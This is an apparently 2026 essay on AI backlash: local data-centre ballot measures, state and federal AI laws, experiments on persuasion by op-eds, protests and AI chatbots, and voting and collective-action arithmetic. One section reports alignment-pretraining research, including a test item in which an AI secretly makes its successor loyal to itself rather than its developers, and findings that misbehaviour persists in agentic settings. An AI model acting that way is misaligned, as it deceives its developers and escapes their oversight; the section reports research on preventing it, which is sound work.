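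An issue that is the top concern of only 3% of voters can decide a close race. If a third of those voters switch parties over it, 1% of the electorate moves from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by two points. But most people who disliked data centres didn't switch. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans.

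PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. The issue may not explain these victories, because Democrats won almost everywhere, in an election that CBS News (2026) describes as a referendum on President Trump. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, so that the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try a new issue.

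Politicians' actions before the election are better evidence. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He had little reason to break with the industry, and with a president of his own party, unless he feared the voters. His promise was weaker than it sounded, because the state shut down its automatic permit system only after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out. Abbott lost anyway, to an opponent who called it a pause "in name only". Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, also called for a moratorium, and she won.

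### What the towns decided

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review (2026). Ballotpedia's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters did so in 46 of 47 measures, a higher total because it covers the whole year up to 13 November. Six towns had therefore voted earlier in the year, and all six favoured limits. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 45 measures on election day alone, since trackers disagree about which zoning questions and development agreements to include.

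These towns aren't a fair sample of the country. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones, and people tend to collect signatures where they expect to win. Still, 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, so many other towns would probably have voted the same way.

The apparent exceptions are ambiguous. In Harwood, North Dakota, people voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large projects. The mayor denied that this was a simple referendum on data centres, and the multibillion-dollar one already planned there would have gone ahead either way (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let their town issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre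 (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Construction had already begun. This suggests that people may be more willing to accept a site once construction has started, though one town is very little evidence.

The limits vary a good deal. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Urbana, Hubbard and three other towns banned all data centres. One Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some places adopted moratoriums of about 180 days to give officials time to write rules. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The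 New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Several measures in Illinois and one in New Jersey were only advisory, so officials may ignore them.

A 25-megawatt limit allows ordinary data centres but blocks the enormous campuses that AI companies want. In many cases, however, state law protects projects that are already approved. A National Law Review article advising developers reports early signs that existing sites are becoming more valuable because competitors will find it harder to build new ones. Voters who wanted to punish the industry may therefore have helped the companies that built first.

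Winning a vote doesn't guarantee that officials will act on it. Residents of a township in Adams County, Ohio, had been trying since the beginning of 2026 to pause an Amazon data centre. They formed a zoning committee, wrote rules and won the vote on 3 November. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026) reports that when they then asked the township's trustees for a one-year moratorium, the trustees took no action and left by the back door. Amazon's lawyers had written that day to say the company would apply to continue under the new rules.

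### State laws that reach frontier companies

The town measures control where companies may put their computers, while California also regulates how companies develop the most capable models. Its first attempt to do so failed. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Polls commissioned by the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a dangerous setting might do as much harm.

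A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require independent audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's current revenue. The leading companies had already published safety policies voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Public concern may have helped get a law passed, but the law's contents are close to what the companies could accept. Even the role of public concern in getting it passed is uncertain, because an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto also recommended more transparency.

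The federal government has tried to stop states from passing such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The House had passed the ban in May. The Senate margin overstates senators' opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had also fought the ban, but they had their own powers to protect as well as their voters' opinions to represent.

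President Trump returned to the idea that December with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Neither the order nor the steps that followed it are statutes, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, but they may still have had an effect. Elon Musk's AI company and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notices to the people affected, and a privacy group complains that it drops important safety and testing requirements.

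In 2026, by contrast, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law although an industry association had asked him to veto it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill resembling SB 53 but plans to reintroduce it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will put duties similar to California's on the same large developers. Such laws are a small part of state AI policy. The industry association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of those concerned particular uses of AI, such as faked images, rather than the training of frontier models.

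### What changed in Washington

In mid-September, Trump complained of "negative forces" behind the calls for caution. About two weeks later, he signed the voluntary accord on safety audits, which no court can enforce. He may have been responding to the polls, with an election five weeks away, or to the attack on Hugging Face. In either case, a president who wanted to avoid binding rules would have had good reason to sign a voluntary accord.

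The election gave Democrats at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities let Democrats hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but Trump can veto their bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

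The clearest change since the election is to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that covers only developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The original bill would have barred states from putting new duties on AI developers for openness about risk, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to the changes.

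The timing and content suggest the election mattered, since Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to get a bill through the House. But most voters who gave her party its majority were probably thinking about prices and Trump. If so, AI policy shifted largely because of votes people cast for other reasons.

Two other moves in November are weak evidence that the election changed policy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and energy costs, which includes protection for electricity customers against the cost of supplying data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election can't explain where it came from. A week after the vote, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas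 data centres. The rule affects frontier AI much more directly than any town's ban does, but it came during a scandal over Nvidia and a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China, which explains the timing better than the election does.

### Does policy follow opinion?

The best-known study of this question, *Testing Theories of American Politics* by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on US policy after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, both of which had substantial effects. The study covered 1,779 proposed policy changes on which pollsters had questioned Americans between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with average incomes and among the richest tenth, recorded which interest groups were for and against it, and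 checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. The government adopted a change about 30% of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it, and only about 43% of the time when 80% did. If AI were a typical issue, support of 55% to 77% would suggest that a limit on its pace had roughly a one in three chance, or slightly better, of becoming policy within four years. This estimate is rough because the 2026 polls asked about the pace of AI in general, not a particular law.

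Critics think Gilens and Page's study understates the public's influence. Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it is difficult to tell whose opinion the government followed. Simulations by Omar Bashir (2015) showed that the study's method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of the study's 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Gilens and Page can reply that ordinary people who get what they want mainly when richer people want it too are lucky rather than powerful. Paul Burstein's review of earlier research, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), found that opinion generally affects policy, and more so when the issue is important to the public.

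The bias towards the status quo may explain why AI's opponents do much better in towns than in Congress. A data centre needs local approval, so a town can stop one by refusing. A safety law has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president, and its opponents can block it at any of those stages. The same bias worked against the industry in July 2025, when companies wanted a new law to override the states. Ballot measures also let voters decide directly rather than through legislators, whom lobbyists can influence.

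Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, had trouble turning their money into victories. Mother Jones reports that Musk gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one donor in a single election cycle, though it isn't clear how much of that had to do with AI. The campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1, but the group was on the winning side and has an interest in looking like the underdog.

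Campaign money can influence policy even when it fails to win an election. Few voters follow the wording of an audit requirement, while companies pay people to read every draft. In California's legislative races, at least 20% of all contributions came from Google, Meta and other large technology interests. A company might benefit from its contributions even if several of its favoured candidates lose, provided that the winners listen to its objections when they write the next bill like SB 53.

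### Whether any of this slows frontier AI

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks voters were really asking for a pause in AI development. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) cites polls showing support for a pause among voters of both parties. He founded a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he was likely to interpret the result that way. But the CBS exit poll gives his interpretation some support, because people's views of data centres were correlated with their views of AI itself.

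Voters usually gave more local reasons, such as water, noise, farmland and electricity prices. A canvasser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that Joel Specht, who organised a ballot measure in Conneaut, objected to any development on viable farmland, which would presumably include a warehouse. A pollster could test Krueger's reading by asking opponents whether they would accept a data centre that paid for its own power, used little water and stood a hundred miles away. Those who still said no would be objecting to AI rather than to the data centre's local effects.

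Companies are already preparing for the second group. Shortly after the election, an industry organisation pledged that its members would pay the full cost of their power and use as little water as possible. If they keep the pledge, they may remove much of the opposition without slowing model training.

Krueger agrees that a moratorium on new data centres wouldn't be enough. He wants manufacturers to stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models, but no measure on the November ballot did anything of this kind. His group of researchers estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips.

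Construction already under way limits what the votes can do in the short run. Praveen Agrawal, who heads the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV (2026) that the capacity being built should keep new models on schedule through 2028, and that the greater risk is to later projects. He isn't an AI researcher and offers no calculation, but his forecast is plausible because approved projects often have legal protection and large data centres take years to build. Investors were more worried, and on the Thursday after the election Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% and AMD's fell 17.3%. But share prices reflect expected profits, which higher electricity and land costs could reduce even if research continued at the same speed.

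Developers can also build somewhere else. An industry lobbyist told WVXU that he hoped Ohio wouldn't "send us to other states", and analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect some projects to move. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, and its new governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. Suppose half of the Texas capacity already has its approvals, she stops the other half, and two thirds of what she stops moves to other states. The country would then lose about 4% of its planned capacity (1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3), and the relocated projects would open later than planned.

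A company short of computing power could prioritize training its next frontier model and serve fewer customers or charge them more. Local limits would therefore probably reduce the use of AI before they slowed the training of the most capable systems. They would slow training too if so many states adopted them that developers had nowhere convenient to build, or if delays lasted long enough for companies to use up the capacity they are building now.

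## Measuring what one text or protest does to people and to AI models

An election combines millions of choices, so it is hard to tell what one article or one marcher contributed. Researchers can measure small contributions better when chance decides who reads an article or which town's rally gets rained on, because the people affected are then much like the people who aren't. Several such studies have found surprisingly large effects, but fewer researchers have checked how long those effects last.

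### News articles and public conversation

Newspapers tend to cover what people are already talking about, so a burst of discussion after an article doesn't show that the article caused it. To test whether articles do cause discussion, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small media outlets for *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. Between 2014 and 2016, groups of these outlets published articles on subjects the researchers had approved and on dates they chose at random. Because the dates were random, any consistent rise in discussion could be attributed to the articles rather than to the news of the day.

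The articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the week, equal to about 62.7% of the posts on one ordinary day. That implies about 21,000 posts on an ordinary day (13,166 divided by 0.627) and 147,000 in an ordinary week, so the articles increased the week's posts by roughly 9%, which is still a lot for a few small outlets to add to a national conversation.

Several outlets published together each time, so the experiment doesn't measure what a single article does. It also counts posts rather than opinions, so an angry reply to an article counts as much as a post by someone it convinced.

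### What an op-ed does to its readers

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, measured opinions directly. Morton (2018), in *Weird Science*, reports that they enrolled 3,567 people online and randomly assigned each to a control group or one of five op-eds. Readers moved towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which Coppock and colleagues consider equivalent to 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect lasted at least a month. Opinions on other issues hardly changed, so readers seem to have responded to the argument itself. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts.

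A parallel experiment on elites found only slightly smaller effects. That is encouraging for anyone who writes for officials and their staff, who are much more involved in decisions than most readers.

But these people read the op-eds because researchers asked them to. In ordinary life, most people never see a given op-ed, and many who read it already agree with it. The experiment measures how strongly an op-ed affects its readers, not how many people it reaches.

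Repetition can make up for some of the fading, though most writers can't repeat an argument to the same readers every day for decades. *Tabloid media campaigns and public opinion* studies the effects of a boycott of *The Sun*. Many people around Liverpool boycotted the newspaper after it falsely blamed the football fans who died in the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. *The Sun* spent the following decades attacking the European Union, and people in the boycott area became less hostile to the EU than similar people elsewhere.

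### Rain on a protest

A large protest and a large vote for the same cause may both come from anger that was already there. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to separate the effect of protests from that of existing anger. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. Rain kept people away in some places, but whether it rained was unrelated to how conservative a place was.

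To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose rallies drew 1,000 people on average in dry counties and 600 in rainy ones that were otherwise similar, and Republicans later won 2,000 more votes in the dry counties. Dividing 2,000 votes by the 400 extra protesters gives five votes per extra protester. Madestam and colleagues' actual estimate was also well above one. Places with good weather later had a stronger local movement and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterms, and members of Congress responded to large protests in their districts by voting more conservatively.

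The method assumes that rain affected later votes only by keeping protesters at home. If sunshine also made for better television pictures, the calculation would include the pictures' effect in the effect of crowd size. Large weather systems also bring rain to many neighbouring counties at once, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties.

The effect on votes appeared more than eighteen months after the rallies. A likely reason is that a rally brings together people who then go on organising, whereas someone who reads an op-ed usually does not join a group. In their earlier working paper, Madestam and colleagues found that the weather on the day of the rallies also predicted later donations, media coverage and online activity, which supports this explanation.

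A protest about AI may not bring in the same number of votes per protester as the Tea Party protests did, because Tea Party supporters had an obvious party to vote for, while people who want to slow AI down belong to both parties. The Tea Party result is better evidence that one protester can bring in more than one vote than of how many votes an AI protester would bring in.

### Messages about AI risk

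People who campaign for limits on AI disagree about whether to talk about human extinction or about harms closer to everyday life. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They also point out that Google searches for AI regulation stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

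By contrast, an event at Harvard seems to have raised attendees' estimates of the risk from AI. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

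| Knowledge of the topic beforehand | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

The evidence is weak. The survey had no control group and no follow-up, about half of the audience isn't in the matched sample, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. People who have just listened to a persuasive guest may also feel obliged to give a higher number. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

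The two findings are compatible, because people who spend an evening at a talk on extinction have already overcome the reluctance that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. Extinction may be a poor subject for getting strangers' attention but a good one for people who are already listening. Trippenbach and colleagues also have an interest, since most of them work for campaigning organisations. But voters' complaints about data centres in November 2026 were mostly about bills, water and noise, which fits their view that people mobilise over things they can see.

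Messages can also make people more favourable to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for AI. But in a commercial test, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), people disbelieved many of the claims about miraculous advances in health. Some conservative men in that test worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

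The wording of a poll question may change measured support about as much as a good op-ed does. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll for an advocacy group, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question's framing. Part of that range reflects real differences between the kinds of oversight described, but a campaigner who reports a ten-point gain after a message should still show that the groups being compared answered exactly the same question.

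### Machines that out-argue people

Until recently, only people could argue with a stranger and adapt to the answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who might be human or AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared these shifts with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

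| Persuader | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, researched them for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the average AI model. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

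AI seems to persuade more than debaters mostly because it writes more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly couldn't tell when their partner said something false.

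In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Labeling AI-written messages probably won't restore the human advantage. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about public policy. Telling them that AI had written it didn't make it less persuasive.

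### From readers to lasting opinions

These measurements allow a rough estimate of what one op-ed achieves. Suppose 50,000 people open one that calls for mandatory audits of AI companies.

| Assumption | People |
|---|---|
| Two in five of those who open it read it properly (a guess) | 20,000 |
| It shifts opinion by 5 points, half of Coppock and colleagues' lower figure, because many readers already agree | 1,000 |
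| 5% of the shift is left after about ten months, as with the human persuaders | 50 |

So one reader in 400 still holds a different opinion because of the op-ed. The estimate treats a shift of five points as five people in a hundred changing sides, although many more people may each move a little. It also assumes that an op-ed's effect fades like a conversation's, which nobody has tested beyond a month, and that readers don't pass the argument on. If 14% of the effect survived, as it did after a conversation with AI, the answer would be 140. Uncertainty in the human figure alone puts the answer anywhere from zero to about 260.

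AI can write the same argument for almost nothing, but somebody still has to read it. Suppose a campaign holds a million conversations of 14 minutes each, and 1.9% of the people keep their new opinion. That is 19,000 people. The conversations would take 233,000 hours, and at the £12 an hour that the experimenters paid, that time would cost £2.8 million, or about £150 for each lasting change. A campaign would find it hard to get so much attention without paying. Companies whose chatbots already talk to hundreds of millions of people don't have this problem. They could influence opinion cheaply by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and they have a stake in any debate about regulating AI.

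Chatbots make it less valuable for a human writer to restate a familiar case, since anyone can now ask one for it and get more facts, faster. New evidence probably loses much less of its value. If claims are what persuade people, someone who uncovers a new fact about an AI company gives every later persuader, human or machine, another claim to use. Writers whose readers already trust them may also keep an advantage, because the persuaders in the experiments were all strangers. If both sides of a dispute use equally good AI, much of what each side gains may cancel out, but the text they produce would still compete for attention with everything else people read.

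### What AI models learn from writing about AI

Text about AI can also affect AI without persuading anyone, because companies pretrain models on it. If most of the stories and articles about AI in a model's training data describe machines that deceive their makers, the model might do the same when it answers as an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion *tokens*, the pieces of text (often whole words) that a model reads. They left the web text unchanged for one version and removed most discussion of AI for another. For others, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either badly or well.

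They then gave each version 2,671 questions with two possible answers. In one question, which the team based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its own successor can make the successor follow its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. All versions later went through the same training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The figures are the share of questions on which a model picked the bad option.

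| Pretraining text | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added only at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Adding good examples worked very well, and most of the benefit survived later training. It also cut bad answers from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents. However, it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

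The evidence that bad stories make models worse is more mixed. Adding them throughout pretraining raised the share of bad answers by only six percentage points and had no effect on the 1,503 other questions. After later training, that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Bad examples did lasting harm only when they were added late in training.

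The starting figure of 44.7% is also hard to interpret. A model that guessed at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the figure may partly reflect a small model's confusion and not a tendency to misbehave. The team averaged over eight versions of each prompt to reduce such noise, but had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools.

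That last difference could matter a good deal. *Alignment midtraining for animals (2026)* describes experiments in which ordinary safety training made a model behave well in chats, but its bad behaviour persisted when it acted as an agent. Later training may therefore look more thorough than it is if researchers test only conversations. Later training can also go wrong in ways that depend on pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment (2026)* reports that, in small models trained in an artificial world, the mix of pretraining data affected how widely bad behaviour spread after the models had learned it in one narrow area. Repeating that experiment with large models and ordinary language would cost too much, according to the paper. Frontier models are far bigger than any of these and get much more extensive later training, so nobody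 knows how large the effect is for them.

### One essay and a curated corpus

A 3,000-word essay is about 4,000 tokens, which is less than one part in a hundred million of a 550-billion-token corpus. Frontier companies train on far more text than that. The documents that Tice and colleagues added came to about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to about 1.4 million such essays. If each essay contributed equally to the effect, one essay would change the rate of bad answers by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

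Tice and colleagues also controlled what the added text covered and when the model saw it. They wrote roughly 2,800 documents for each test question, so the text covered exactly the situations in the test. Half a billion tokens of good examples added at the very end of a training stage had more effect than eleven times as many spread throughout it, at least before later training. Someone who publishes an essay on the web controls none of this, and a company's filters may discard the essay.

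The team also tried more than 5,000 stories with kind and reliable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. These stories were far less effective than the targeted documents. This could be because much of their text is plot and scenery, or because they don't resemble the test questions. If the second explanation is right, the targeted documents are less effective than they look.

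An essay could have more influence than its length suggests if thousands of other pages copy or discuss it. It could also reach a model through someone who builds a training corpus. Something like this happened with *AI 2027*. Tice and colleagues used it as a source for their test questions, then wrote training documents about the same situations. The scenario influenced those models because a few researchers had read it and thought it important, rather than because it had appeared on the web.

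Some people worry that by warning about deceptive AI they help to create it. Removing nearly all discussion of AI reduced bad answers by about ten points after later training, but this required replacing 9% of the pretraining documents. Adding good examples and leaving the warnings in reduced them by almost 29 points. Developers can therefore do more to counter the effect of gloomy text by adding good examples than all its writers could by keeping quiet, and the writers' silence would deprive human readers of the warnings.

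## Adding up individual contributions

One essay makes up less than a hundred-millionth of a model's training text, and most things that one person can do about AI look about as small. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard reason for not bothering. He pointed out that the members of a large group can all want the same thing and still do nothing to get it. If campaigners win a law that makes AI safer, everybody benefits, including people who didn't campaign. Each campaigner has to do her own share of the work but hardly changes the result, so anyone who cares only about her own interests will leave the work to others. Olson thought small groups had an advantage, because one member might gain enough to make it worth doing all the work herself. On his theory, a handful of AI companies should find it much easier to organise than millions of worried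 voters.

*Replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would have made the same contribution anyway, makes the argument stronger. Many people write about AI, so if one stops, another will probably soon publish something similar, much as inventors duplicate each other's inventions. The scale of investment strengthens the argument further. A $100 donation to a safety campaign is about one part in 800 million of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. In its strongest form, the argument is that one person supplies a tiny part of what a campaign needs, someone else would probably have supplied it, and far richer people are working against the campaign.

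The comparison with investment is the weakest part of the argument. A campaign has to change a decision about how companies may use the money, which doesn't require outspending Anthropic's investors. An official who delays a release, for example, can leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle without spending billions herself.

Olson's argument depends on people caring only about themselves. Suppose a law would be worth $30 to each of 340 million Americans, and an evening of volunteering raises its chance of passing by one in ten million. The volunteer's own expected gain is three millionths of a dollar, but the expected gain to all Americans together is about $1,000. The evening is therefore well spent for someone who counts everyone's benefit equally, even though it would be pointless for a selfish person. Whether one in ten million is a sensible figure depends on how people's contributions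 combine.

### Equal shares

The simplest method is to divide the total effect by the number of contributors. It gives the right answer when each contribution adds the same amount whatever other people do. If 10,000 people each give $50 to pay researchers who cost $100 an hour, they buy 5,000 hours of research, so each donor adds half an hour.

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that this method can go badly wrong in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, as Philosophy Now retells it, a hundred people are in danger and four rescuers are enough to save them. A fifth rescuer's equal share would be 20 lives, but she would save nobody, so she should help someone elsewhere. In another, only four people are available and the rescue needs all of them, but one could leave and save fifty other people by herself. Judged by equal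 shares, she should leave, because fifty is more than her share of 25, but the hundred people would then die.

A campaign can resemble either rescue. If a committee has already heard five economists argue for audits of AI companies, a sixth may add nothing. But if it needs an engineer who has worked on frontier models and only one is willing to testify, the hearing may depend on her.

Equal shares also fail when a group does more than enough to produce a result. Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, yet together they killed him. Parfit at first thought such cases required people to consider what they do together. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and concluded that each person need only ask what her own act can be expected to achieve.

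He illustrates the idea with ten miners trapped together by rising water in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is certain not to have the best possible result, but it is the right choice, because closing either of the others saves only five people on average. Someone deciding whether to write to a senator similarly can't find out whether her letter will matter, so she has to weigh the possible results by their probabilities.

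### Votes

In a vote, one person's contribution either decides the outcome or has no effect on it. The chance that it decides the outcome is called the *pivotal probability*. Suppose a million other people vote on a law, each as if by tossing a fair coin. One more vote decides the result only if the others split exactly 500,000 to 500,000. The chance of an even split among *N* other voters is about √(2/(π*N*)), which for a million voters is about 0.0008, or one in 1,250.

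If each of the million voters has a 51% chance of voting yes, the probability that one vote decides the result is practically zero (about 10<sup>−90</sup>), because the expected margin is 20,000 votes and chance typically moves it by only about 1,000.

Both calculations assume that somebody knows each voter's exact probability. In real elections, forecasters misjudge the level of support, and their errors matter much more than the coin tosses. The last column below allows for a typical error of two percentage points.

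| Expected result | Chance of deciding it, if the odds are known exactly | Chance of deciding it, if the forecast may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 51 to 49 | Practically zero | 1 in 57,000 |
| 55 to 45 | Practically zero | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 60 to 40 | Practically zero | 1 in 13 billion |

With a realistic forecast, a small lead hardly changes the value of a vote, but a large lead makes it nearly worthless. The size of the electorate matters less than people often think, because doubling it halves the chance that one vote decides the result but also doubles the number of people affected. The two effects cancel out for a voter who cares about all of those people.

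Each person has a much better chance of deciding a local vote on a data centre. In a town with about 430 voters, such as Harwood, North Dakota, one more voter would have about a 4% chance of deciding the result if everyone else were equally likely to vote either way. Harwood's actual vote wasn't close, so no single voter decided it.

### An unknown tipping point

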